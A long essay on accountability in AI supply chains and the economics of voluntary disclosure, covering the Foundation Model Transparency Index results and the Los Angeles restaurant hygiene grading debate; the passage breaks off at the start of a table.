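Until December 2027, what the retailer can find out depends mostly on what it negotiates with the software firm. Many buyers begin with a questionnaire before signing, when they have the most leverage. In 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large employers that included Walmart and IBM, released one for hiring software with 55 questions on 13 topics. But the answers are the seller's statements about itself, and the seller may face few consequences for a false one unless the answers are part of the contract.

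A contract can also cover what happens after the sale. The retailer might ask for bias test results for every new version, notice before the software firm switches to a different language model, and the right to send in an auditor or cancel the contract. In 2020 the City of Amsterdam published standard clauses along these lines for buying algorithmic systems, and public buyers across the EU have had model clauses for AI since 2023. A small retailer could copy the wording, though it would lack a city's bargaining power.

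These rights get weaker further up the chain. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large AI providers offer most customers non-negotiable standard terms. These typically let the provider change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. The software firm can promise the retailer notice of changes to its own scoring rule, but it can't safely promise notice of changes to the model if the model company hasn't promised it any. Questionnaires have the same problem, because a firm may honestly answer that its supplier doesn't disclose the information.

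### Relying on a supplier without checking

Companies often rely on a supplier because they have worked with it before, even when they could ask for more information. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 71 people who build, sell or use language models. Some customers trusted a provider's new language model because the provider's older software had served them well, although that software was a different kind of product. A product manager at one of these customers wondered whether they should "trust but verify" instead.

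Information also got lost because each side expected the other to pass it on. A customer service agent at a provider described early trials in which testers should have learned all the limits of the service. The provider didn't have time to explain them during the sessions, so it trusted the customer to do so and didn't check. A product manager at a provider said people assume a problem is the responsibility of someone further along, so it "gets kicked down the line, and is never addressed".

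Some product managers and customers didn't realise that suppliers keep updating the components of a language model service, so they went on trusting a system that had changed since they assessed it. Three developers who knew about the updates permanently distrusted the service because any update might break it. A dated notice of each change would help both groups and reveal few trade secrets.

The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. Forty-eight of the 71 people interviewed worked for two model providers, and three of the five researchers worked at ServiceNow, a company that sells software built on language models. That probably gave the researchers unusually frank access to providers, but their account of the customers' side is based on far fewer people.

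### Why no organisation sees or controls the whole chain

Better habits would only partly solve the problem. To judge the risks of the hiring product, someone would need to know both how the companies built it and how the retailer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no organisation knows enough about both, or has enough control over them, to assess the risks reliably.

Testing each part separately isn't enough, because harm can come from how the parts combine. When something goes wrong, the retailer sees only a strange shortlist and may struggle to work out which company's component caused it.

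The chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video system that sends an image to a separate facial recognition service only if it detects a face, and may then alert a third system depending on whose face it is. Nobody can list all the participants until the system has run. Schnurr describes a similar difficulty with AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling on other software. If the hiring product became an agent that looked up applicants' former employers online, it might use a search engine whose operator did not know it was contributing to a recruitment decision. The software firm would find it very hard to get a written agreement from that operator, and it is unclear whether the AI Act would require one.

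Cloud services can separate companies that depend heavily on each other. A software firm that rents a language model through a cloud provider may have no contract with the company that trained the model. It then has to send questions about the model through the cloud provider, which may not know the answers.

Not knowing who is downstream also affects what records a company keeps. Cobbe and colleagues observe that an organisation may not know what information to keep, or in what form, if it doesn't know whom it may have to account to. The model company might delete test results broken down by dialect because no customer has ever asked for them, and the software firm might need them a year later.

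Their case rests on legal and technical argument with examples, not on measurements. Interviews by Balayn and colleagues give it some support, because the language model supply chains they studied involved more than five organisations.

### How modular work moves responsibility elsewhere

Engineers deliberately limit what they need to know about each other's work. They build software from modules, self-contained parts that others can use without understanding what is inside, so that large groups can work quickly. The approach has been standard since the 1970s, and engineers call its principle "information hiding".

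Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with that harm was the job of someone outside their team.

Interviewees' answers depended on where they worked in the supply chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models said his only concern about its possible uses was that people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He said a customer might use the pipes as gun barrels, but he didn't know how he could stop that, "because I didn't make the gun".

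Further down the supply chain, an engineer had assembled a machine translation demo from existing parts. He declined full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. He also didn't think dealing with biased translations was his job, because he expected any engineer who used the demo to know about bias. He thought the final responsibility "lies at the client's side". He seemed to regard this as a plain description of how the work is organised, and Widder and Nafus didn't think he was making excuses.

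The person closest to the users was a technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients. The company chose its customers carefully, which gave it some control over how they used the product. Yet he was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about depending on Facebook's headset and platform, which he compared to building on sand.

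The engineers had a point about control, because someone who writes a general training method can't foresee most of its uses, while a firm that sells hiring software knows what its customers will do with it. But if developers at the top of the chain leave those below to deal with harm, and those below assume that the parts they received are sound, no one examines the parts. Ethics checklists and model cards don't fix this by themselves, because completing them requires each engineer to understand the whole chain, and engineers' jobs are designed so that they don't have to. Widder and Nafus would rather strengthen working relationships between neighbouring companies, so that an engineer is responsible for a particular connection instead of every conceivable outcome.

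The study is small, it predates the spread of ChatGPT, and all but one of the interviewees were men. It records how engineers talk about responsibility, which may differ from what they do when a customer reports a problem.

### A score for what a customer can see

If companies see so little of their supply chains, it might help to measure how little. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions*, adapted a visibility score that other researchers had developed for manufacturing. The user of a model lists everything and everyone that contributed to it, then rates the available information about each contributor from 1 to 4 for quantity (*q*), accuracy (*a*) and freshness (*f*). A contributor's score is

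√(*q* × √(*a* × *f*))

and the model's score is the average for all contributors. The lowest possible result is 1 and the highest is 4.

In their example, the contributors are a dataset, the person who labelled it and the engineer who trained the model. A company that has just built the model knows everything about them and scores 4. A few years later, staff have moved on and the files have aged. The company's information about the dataset now rates 3 for quantity and freshness but 2 for accuracy, which gives a score of √(3 × √(2 × 3)) ≈ 2.71. Its information about each of the two people rates 3 on every measure, so the average across the three contributors falls to 2.90.

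An outside model with sparse documentation scores 1.19. If the supplier provides full information (4 for quantity) that is reasonably accurate and up to date (3 for each), the model scores 3.46. Users may therefore see more of a well-documented outside product than of an old one their own company built, which is a warning for companies that assume they know their own systems well.

Barclay and colleagues made up these ratings to illustrate the method, and the formula has some odd consequences. Quantity counts for twice as much as accuracy, so a supplier whose documentation was complete, constantly updated and demonstrably false would score √(4 × √(1 × 4)) ≈ 2.83, almost as much as the company with accurate but ageing files. Averaging also hides gaps. If the retailer knew everything about the software firm's data and engineers but almost nothing about the language model, two scores of 4 and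 one of 1 would still average 3, so a buyer would probably learn more from the lowest score than from the mean.

### A documented limit that the customer can't remove

Even with a perfect visibility score, the retailer couldn't change the model. Suppose the model company finds that its model summarises CVs by non-native speakers less accurately, and says so clearly in its documentation. The software firm can't retrain the model, so it copies the warning into the instructions for use it gives the retailer and advises recruiters to check the affected applicants by hand. When a rejected applicant complains, both suppliers can point out that they disclosed the problem, even though neither has changed the model.

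The main objection to relying on disclosure between companies is that it can move blame downstream without moving the power to fix problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who bears the harm in AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Disclosure may make it easier for upstream companies to shift blame by giving them a document to point to.

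The advice to check by hand looks unrealistic in a hypothetical case where the retailer has 2,000 applicants, 300 of them non-native speakers, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking only those 300 would take 25 hours, but the recruiters can't reliably identify them, so they would have to check everyone, which would take about 167 hours. They bought the tool to avoid this work, so they will probably check a few CVs or none.

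Financial incentives can also discourage a repair. Suppose the model company could fix a fault for €2 million, while each of 500 customers could work around it for €20,000. The workarounds would cost €10 million, so the repair would save €8 million overall. But no single customer would pay €2 million to save €20,000, and the model company doesn't bear the cost of the workarounds. Disclosing the fault would inform all 500 customers but wouldn't give them a way to act together. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which in this case is the model company.

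The objection is weaker if the customer has options. The software firm could stop its scoring rule from relying on the summaries, switch to another model or refuse to sell the product for jobs that attract many non-native speakers. It wouldn't know to do any of this without the warning. Disclosure works well when the customer can easily handle a limit itself. For example, if the documentation says that the model reads only the first ten pages of a file, the software firm can split long CVs, and nobody needs to rebuild the model.

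Real customers may have fewer options than this suggests. Balayn and colleagues found companies relying on systems they didn't trust, in some cases because they had no alternative. A warning can do little to help a customer in that position.

Whether disclosure also shifts legal blame depends on the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. But the directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't compensate someone for a lost job opportunity. The employer would usually be the first to face a discrimination claim, even if it leases its hiring tool.

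Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act in 2023 for a similar mismatch. The draft could have made a company several steps downstream responsible for how someone else had trained and tested a model. They feared that companies unable to meet this duty would pretend to. The documentation duty in the final Act only partly addresses this, because the model company can meet it by accurately describing the model's problem with non-native speakers, while the software firm remains responsible for the whole hiring product.

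### Duties that fit each role, or a map of suppliers

The software industry also objects to rules that make companies responsible for things they can't control. In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026), its trade association, BSA, argues that each company's duties should fit its role, since each sees only its own part of the chain. BSA argues that customers are better protected when the law gives each company duties it can carry out, because whoever is best placed to deal with a risk then has to do so.

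This is a sensible principle, and it would spare the retailer from vouching for training data it has never seen. But deciding who is best placed is difficult. BSA points to privacy law, which distinguishes controllers, the companies that decide how and why to process personal data, from processors, which act on a controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues cite the same distinction as an example of legal roles that misdescribe who has power. A small business that buys an AI service will probably count as the controller, although it has no access to the provider's systems. The provider largely determines what the service does, yet it may count as a processor, with fewer obligations.

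*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. Under that test, the model company would bear much of the responsibility for the poor summaries, because it made the model, knows about the fault and can repair it. BSA might accept this, since it wants duties to go to whoever can best address a risk. But its example of what a model developer can do is to describe issues in the model's design and training, and a law that required only this would not fix the summaries.

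*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that when companies take responsibility only for the components they directly control, they may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. A public record of who supplies whom would make it harder for them to deny any connection to those harms. Clothing brands have faced a similar problem. Widder recalls in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that Nike at first disavowed the sweatshop conditions in which subcontractors made its shoes. In 2005 the company published a list of its factories, so that anyone who found abuses in one of them could connect that factory to Nike.

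With a list of the suppliers in the hiring chain, a regulator that found a fault in one language model could identify every hiring product built on it. A retailer that bought a second tool to check the first would learn whether both relied on the same model and were therefore likely to make the same mistakes. A rejected applicant would know which companies to ask. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that records which participant holds each layer of a system, and adds that recording a downstream company as the owner doesn't in itself make that company responsible for layers it can't control.

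Such a list could help competitors learn how a product works and help attackers choose which supplier to target. It would go out of date whenever a firm switched models, and it wouldn't fix any problems by itself. But assigning duties by role requires knowing who has which role, and roles can change, as they do when the retailer uses a chat assistant to screen CVs. To pass information upstream, Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, in which an AI provider would ask its customers what they intend to do. They caution that such checks may reveal only one or two steps of a chain, but in the hiring example two steps would be enough for the model company to learn that a retailer is using its model to choose whom to interview.

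## Why companies publish or withhold information voluntarily

Suppose the software firm has measured how often its hiring product wrongly turns down people with career breaks. Nobody has asked for the figure, and no law yet requires the firm to publish it. Two economists argued in 1981 that even a firm with a mediocre figure will publish it, because buyers will assume the worst about any firm that stays silent. AI companies rarely meet all the conditions for this argument, and the ways they fall short help explain why some publish so much more than others.

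### Why silence should not last

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each. He may say nothing or state a minimum, but he can't lie, because the buyer can open the box later and count. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller can't do better than to state the true number, even if he is a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

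Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom's argument requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. The second condition is hard to meet, because a retailer that has never heard of a bias test won't notice that the result is missing.

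The argument also works with several competing firms. Suppose five firms sell hiring software with safety scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and each firm knows only its own score. If a firm discloses its score, buyers will pay a price equal to that score. They value a silent firm at the average score of all the silent firms.

| Round | Scores of the silent firms | Value of a silent firm | Firms that now disclose |
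|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 2 | 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | None |

Each time the better firms disclose, the average score of the firms still silent falls, which gives the next-best firm a reason to disclose too. In the end only the worst firm is silent, and people can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Real firms wouldn't need to go through it step by step, because they could foresee the outcome and disclose at once.

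### What stops the sequence

Unravelling often fails in practice, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of the main theoretical questions about disclosure. The simplest reason is that a firm may have to pay for tests and lawyers, or reveal something useful to competitors.

Suppose disclosure costs each of the five firms 30. The firm at 100 still discloses, because it keeps 70 instead of 50. The firm at 75 would keep only 45, so it waits at first. Once the best firm has disclosed, the average of the silent firms falls to 37.5, and the firm at 75 discloses as well. That leaves the firms at 0, 25 and 50, with an average of 25. The firm at 50 would keep only 20 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and no more firms disclose.

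If three firms sell products worth 50, 25 and 0, and buyers can't tell them apart, buyers will pay the average of 25 for each. If disclosure cost less than 12.5, every firm except the worst would disclose. If it cost more than 50, no firm would, not even the one with the best product. So buyers need some idea of what disclosure costs before they can treat silence as a sign of a poor product.

The sequence can also stop because buyers aren't suspicious enough when a company withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, and the second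 should guess 1 whenever no number is revealed.

In the experiment, players revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers overestimated the hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. The players who hid numbers had accurate beliefs, on average, about how the others would guess, so hiding a low number was often sensible.

In the example with five firms, suppose disclosure is free but half the buyers value any silent firm at 50 because they infer nothing from its silence. If the firms at 0 and 25 stay silent, the other buyers value them at 12.5. The average valuation of a silent firm is then about 31, so the firm at 25 has no reason to disclose. AI buyers may be especially prone to overvaluing silent firms because they get little feedback. A retailer, for example, seldom learns that its hiring tool rejected a good applicant.

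The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before then, low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. Once all of them had labels, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so shoppers apparently hadn't assumed the worst about the unlabelled bottles.

A firm may also be silent because it doesn't have the information. Suppose there are two firms at each of the five scores, and one of each pair has never run the test. Buyers can't tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result. If the tested firms at 0 and 25 stay silent, they join five untested firms whose average is 50, and buyers value all seven at about 39. The tested firm at 25 is therefore better off staying silent than disclosing its score. Not having the information is a plausible excuse in an AI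 supply chain, where another company may hold it.

Even a firm with a good product, full information and no disclosure costs may prefer not to disclose. The economists Hotz and Xiao showed that better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, so competing firms have to charge less. For example, two vendors whose hiring tools suit different employers may both earn more while employers are unsure how the tools differ.

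Grossman's argument also covers only statements that an outsider can easily verify after the sale. A count of the oranges in a box qualifies, but a promise that the product will make the buyer happy doesn't. "We test our models thoroughly for bias" is closer to the promise. When a claim is hard to verify, Grossman suggested, the seller could offer a warranty against some failure the buyer can observe. Buyers would then be suspicious of a seller who refused.

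Most AI providers refuse to give warranties in their standard terms, with a partial exception for copyright. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover certain business customers against copyright claims over the output of their AI products. The customers got some protection without learning what the models had been trained on, which suggests that a warranty can sometimes replace disclosure. But a warranty given to an employer does not protect a job applicant who is rejected when the employer uses the product.

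### A hundred questions for AI companies

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compared what foundation model developers publish. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language model in the hiring chain, that other companies can build on. Their latest comparison appears to be the December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025).

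It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers.

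The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. For the six companies without their own reports, an AI agent also searched and found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Public information can evidently be hard to find, even for specialists.

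| Company | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score out of 100 | Risk indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Company | 95 | 5 of 5 |
| Writer | Businesses | Company | 72 | 2 of 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Company | 66 | 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic | Both | Researchers | 46 | 3 of 5 |
| Google | Both | Company | 41 | 1 of 5 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Company | 39 | 2 of 5 |
| OpenAI | Both | Company | 35 | 3 of 5 |
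| DeepSeek | Both | Researchers | 32 | 1 of 5 |
| Meta | Consumers | Company | 31 | 1 of 5 |
| Alibaba | Both | Researchers | 26 | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral | Both | Researchers | 18 | 0 of 5 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Researchers | 14 | 0 of 5 |
| xAI | Both | Researchers | 14 | 0 of 5 |

The average was about 41. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models, and most about matters such as terms of use and permitted uses.

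### How the scores fit the theory

Companies published good news more readily than bad news, as the players did in the laboratory game. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that impressive abilities help sell a model, while evidence of risk may help someone sue its developer.

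No company published how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. According to the theory, a developer with very little overlap would say so, which would put pressure on the others to do the same. Perhaps none did because measuring the overlap is expensive or because too few buyers ask about it.

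Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers, and about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. The theory predicts this pattern if business buyers are more sceptical. A company that builds on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and may have staff who can understand what the developer says about its training data. IBM promotes the security, safety and governance of its models to such buyers.

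However, all four business sellers wrote their own reports, and most of the others didn't. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25, partly because a company can reveal things that no outsider could find. Among the seven that wrote their own, the business sellers still averaged about 32 points more than the other three. That makes their lead more convincing, but the comparison covers only seven companies, and Amazon scored slightly lower than Google.

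Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This seems plausible because buyers can judge a famous model partly by trying it, and they may keep using it whatever the developer says about its training data. These developers therefore lose relatively little by withholding information.

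*Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that companies' transparency scores mostly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. High scores are possible, since IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But companies in the same industry can face very different incentives. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, so it may lose much less by describing its methods than a developer that has spent far more on a leading model.

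### Comparing one year with another

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024 and changed the questions in 2025, so the rise and fall do not necessarily mean that the industry became more open and then less open.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relied in 2023 on what companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and they disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each, on average. These disclosures account for much of the rise in scores. They gave the public more information, but because companies made them in response to a request, they don't show that companies had become more open elsewhere.

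For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some questions stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a general description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged only 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of roughly six points compared with 17 overall. So most of the overall drop came from the change in companies, and stricter questions may explain some of the rest. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped writing their own reports, which could have lowered their scores even if they were just as open as before.

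Even so, some companies did publish less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had listed the behaviours it restricted in an earlier model but published no such list for Llama 4. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the average score. Writer and IBM published more, and IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 despite the harder questions.

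### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

Companies now often explain why they leave a question unanswered. Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that secrecy protects its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said more specifically that attackers who knew its data sources might plant harmful material in them, and that competitors who knew how much computing power it had used might combine this with other details to reconstruct its methods.

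Trade secrecy is a fairly good reason to withhold details of computing power and model design. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. They may have had more to protect, or they may have known they could ignore the question without much consequence. But some of the missing information would be of little use to a competitor. For example, the privacy policies of Google, Meta, Amazon and others don't explain whether users who ask a company to delete their personal data can also have it removed from the training data.

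Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a defence, but not always its general outline. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough about how they prevent model theft to earn a point. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Google's concern about planted data is a plausible reason to withhold a list of websites that an attacker could edit, but a less plausible reason to withhold the share of training text in each language.

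*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own operations, so collecting it needn't take much extra work. It also argues that disclosing the vast majority of this information wouldn't expose anyone's personal data. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the Stanford index, also helped write the report, so its support for disclosure isn't independent of the index.

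Companies are less likely to mention lawsuits as a reason for withholding information, but Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage them from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported licensing deals by several developers.

Unlike the flat cost of 30 in the example, fear of a lawsuit weighs most on companies with something to hide. If only companies that had used pirated books risked being sued, buyers would have good reason to distrust silence about data. But copyright law on AI training is still unsettled, so even a company that believes it acted lawfully may not want to give potential plaintiffs a list of its sources.

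The threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from publishing information, much as it discourages them from keeping candid internal records, even though disclosure is partly meant to make lawsuits possible.

### When the company decides what stays secret

Companies know far better than outsiders whether disclosure would harm them, and they benefit if others believe it would. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats this as a conflict between an agent and the principal it is supposed to serve. It argues that organisations that use AI to make decisions are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, including in some private settings. An agent may use secrecy to protect a valuable invention, but also to hide bias or careless work.

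Cofone and Strandburg's article deals with trade secrecy and the fear that people will game the system. In the hiring example, an applicant who knew the scoring rule might fill a CV with keywords unrelated to ability. Cofone and Strandburg count this as gaming because it can win someone a job they don't deserve. An applicant who learns that the tool penalises unexplained career breaks and adds a sentence about parental leave is correcting a mistake, which is socially useful. An employer that calls both gaming can use the first case to justify hiding the rule from everyone.

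Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosing a system's error rates first, since these reveal little about how it works. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 40 per cent of suitable applicants with career breaks and 20 per cent of those without. A regulator could publish both figures without showing competitors how to copy the tool or applicants how to trick it. But a gap that large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to explain the gap or justify its secrecy.

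They also look at which kind of mistake a system makes more often. An employer notices when it hires someone unsuitable but rarely learns that it turned away a good applicant, and the applicant bears most of the harm. The employer might therefore choose a tool that rejects too many people. If a tool wrongly rejects many applicants but leads to few bad hires, that would be a reason to look more closely.

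A company can disclose more information without making it public. It could show its training data to an auditor, give applicants the main factors in their scores and tell competitors nothing. Cofone and Strandburg think that these options leave much narrower legitimate grounds for secrecy. Their argument is persuasive for a hiring tool, because applicants, the regulator and competitors want different things from the same information.

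The proposal has two weaknesses. Nobody knows for certain how rejected applicants would have performed, so the company has to estimate the error rate and can choose a method that makes it look low. Some people will also dispute that a retailer hiring its own staff is an agent of the public, even though the retailer must obey discrimination law. The argument is stronger when a public authority uses the system, because the authority is already supposed to act for the public.

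### Points for reporting, not for conduct

A company can earn points on the Stanford index by describing poor practices clearly. A developer that publishes alarming results from its risk tests earns the same point as one with reassuring results. A company can even earn a point by admitting that it lacks some information, if it names the company that has it. IBM and Writer, for instance, reported that they lack information from customers about how intensively the models are used, which is useful to know but doesn't make anyone safer.

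The index is designed to measure transparency. Some of its points require companies to act as well as report, because a company can't publish the results of a risk test it never ran. Even so, the total is misleading when people treat it as a grade for responsibility. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI met three of the five risk indicators and Writer met two. A software firm choosing a model for its hiring product should care more about those five indicators than about whether the developer published the cost of training.

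A company can also improve its score by learning how to present its answers. In 2025, the researchers supplied sample answers for the first time, and IBM followed their format almost throughout. This probably made its report easier to use, and IBM did publish facts that no competitor would. Still, a company with equally good practices but a smaller policy team might score lower.

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which announced the first edition, Bommasani said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve. There is some evidence that it did. Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new in the second year, and some set up internal procedures to produce their reports. The index also lets customers see which questions a company didn't answer. This makes silence easier to notice, which is one of Milgrom's conditions.

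The effect seems to have weakened since then. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top to the bottom without any obvious loss of customers. The European Union now requires model companies to publish a summary of their training data, so that disclosure is no longer voluntary there.

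## Who can understand and use what is disclosed

A software firm might publish how often its hiring product wrongly rejects people with career breaks. That figure puts pressure on the firm only if someone whose choices matter to the firm reads it and then chooses differently. Many AI disclosures don't change anyone's choices, because the intended readers don't know about them, can't understand them or have no choice to make.

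### How information enters a decision

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined eight American systems of mandatory disclosure and described the successful ones as a cycle. An organisation releases new information, people act differently because of it, and the organisation notices their new choices and changes what it does. Disclosure generally works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people and the organisation.

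People use information if it helps with something they want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and makes sense to them. Rules that made American employers label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their working conditions. Hospital report cards failed for a different reason. Surveys suggested that most patients ignored them and kept asking their doctors, families and friends, even though some hospitals were ten times safer than others.

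The organisation also has to understand how its customers respond. If several retailers drop the hiring product because of its error rate without saying why, the software firm may conclude that a competitor has better advertising. The organisation may also need time to act. Carmakers needed three or four years to design a new model, so they couldn't react quickly when buyers avoided cars that rolled over.

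Fung and colleagues distinguish between disclosure that has effects and disclosure that is effective. A nutrition label meant to reduce the risk of heart disease has an effect but is not effective if it leads a shopper to pick biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat. A retailer could make the same kind of mistake by switching to a hiring tool that treats career breaks fairly but marks down non-native speakers.

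In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) extended the analysis to 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The standard example of successful disclosure is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners didn't see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display an A, B or C in the window.

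In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared inspections, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grades. Hygiene scores rose by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its score before the grades, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. The results suggest that diners paid attention to the grades, restaurants improved their hygiene in response, and fewer people got sick as a result.

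Later evidence casts doubt on the claim that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) uses many more years of data to show that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions were already falling from that peak. The paper also applies the original method to southern counties that had never changed their grading rules and finds the same apparent effect.

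Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply, but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline appeared everywhere at once, before inspectors could have visited most of the restaurants in Los Angeles. The salmonella explanation is more convincing. A single large egg ranch seems to have caused much of the outbreak, and food producers then adopted stricter safety rules.

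The dispute also weakens the finding about hygiene scores, although Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it. Scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to argue for the first explanation. The second is a real possibility, since Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how grading worked. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, acknowledges Ho's evidence of inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

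The evidence that diners respond to disclosure is better. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, found that putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so the improvement came from showing them to people choosing where to eat.

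### AI disclosures that could work like a grade

Few AI disclosures reach people in such a convenient way. The table applies the conditions in Fung and colleagues' account to five of them.

| Disclosure | Reader | Does it arrive when the reader is choosing? | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
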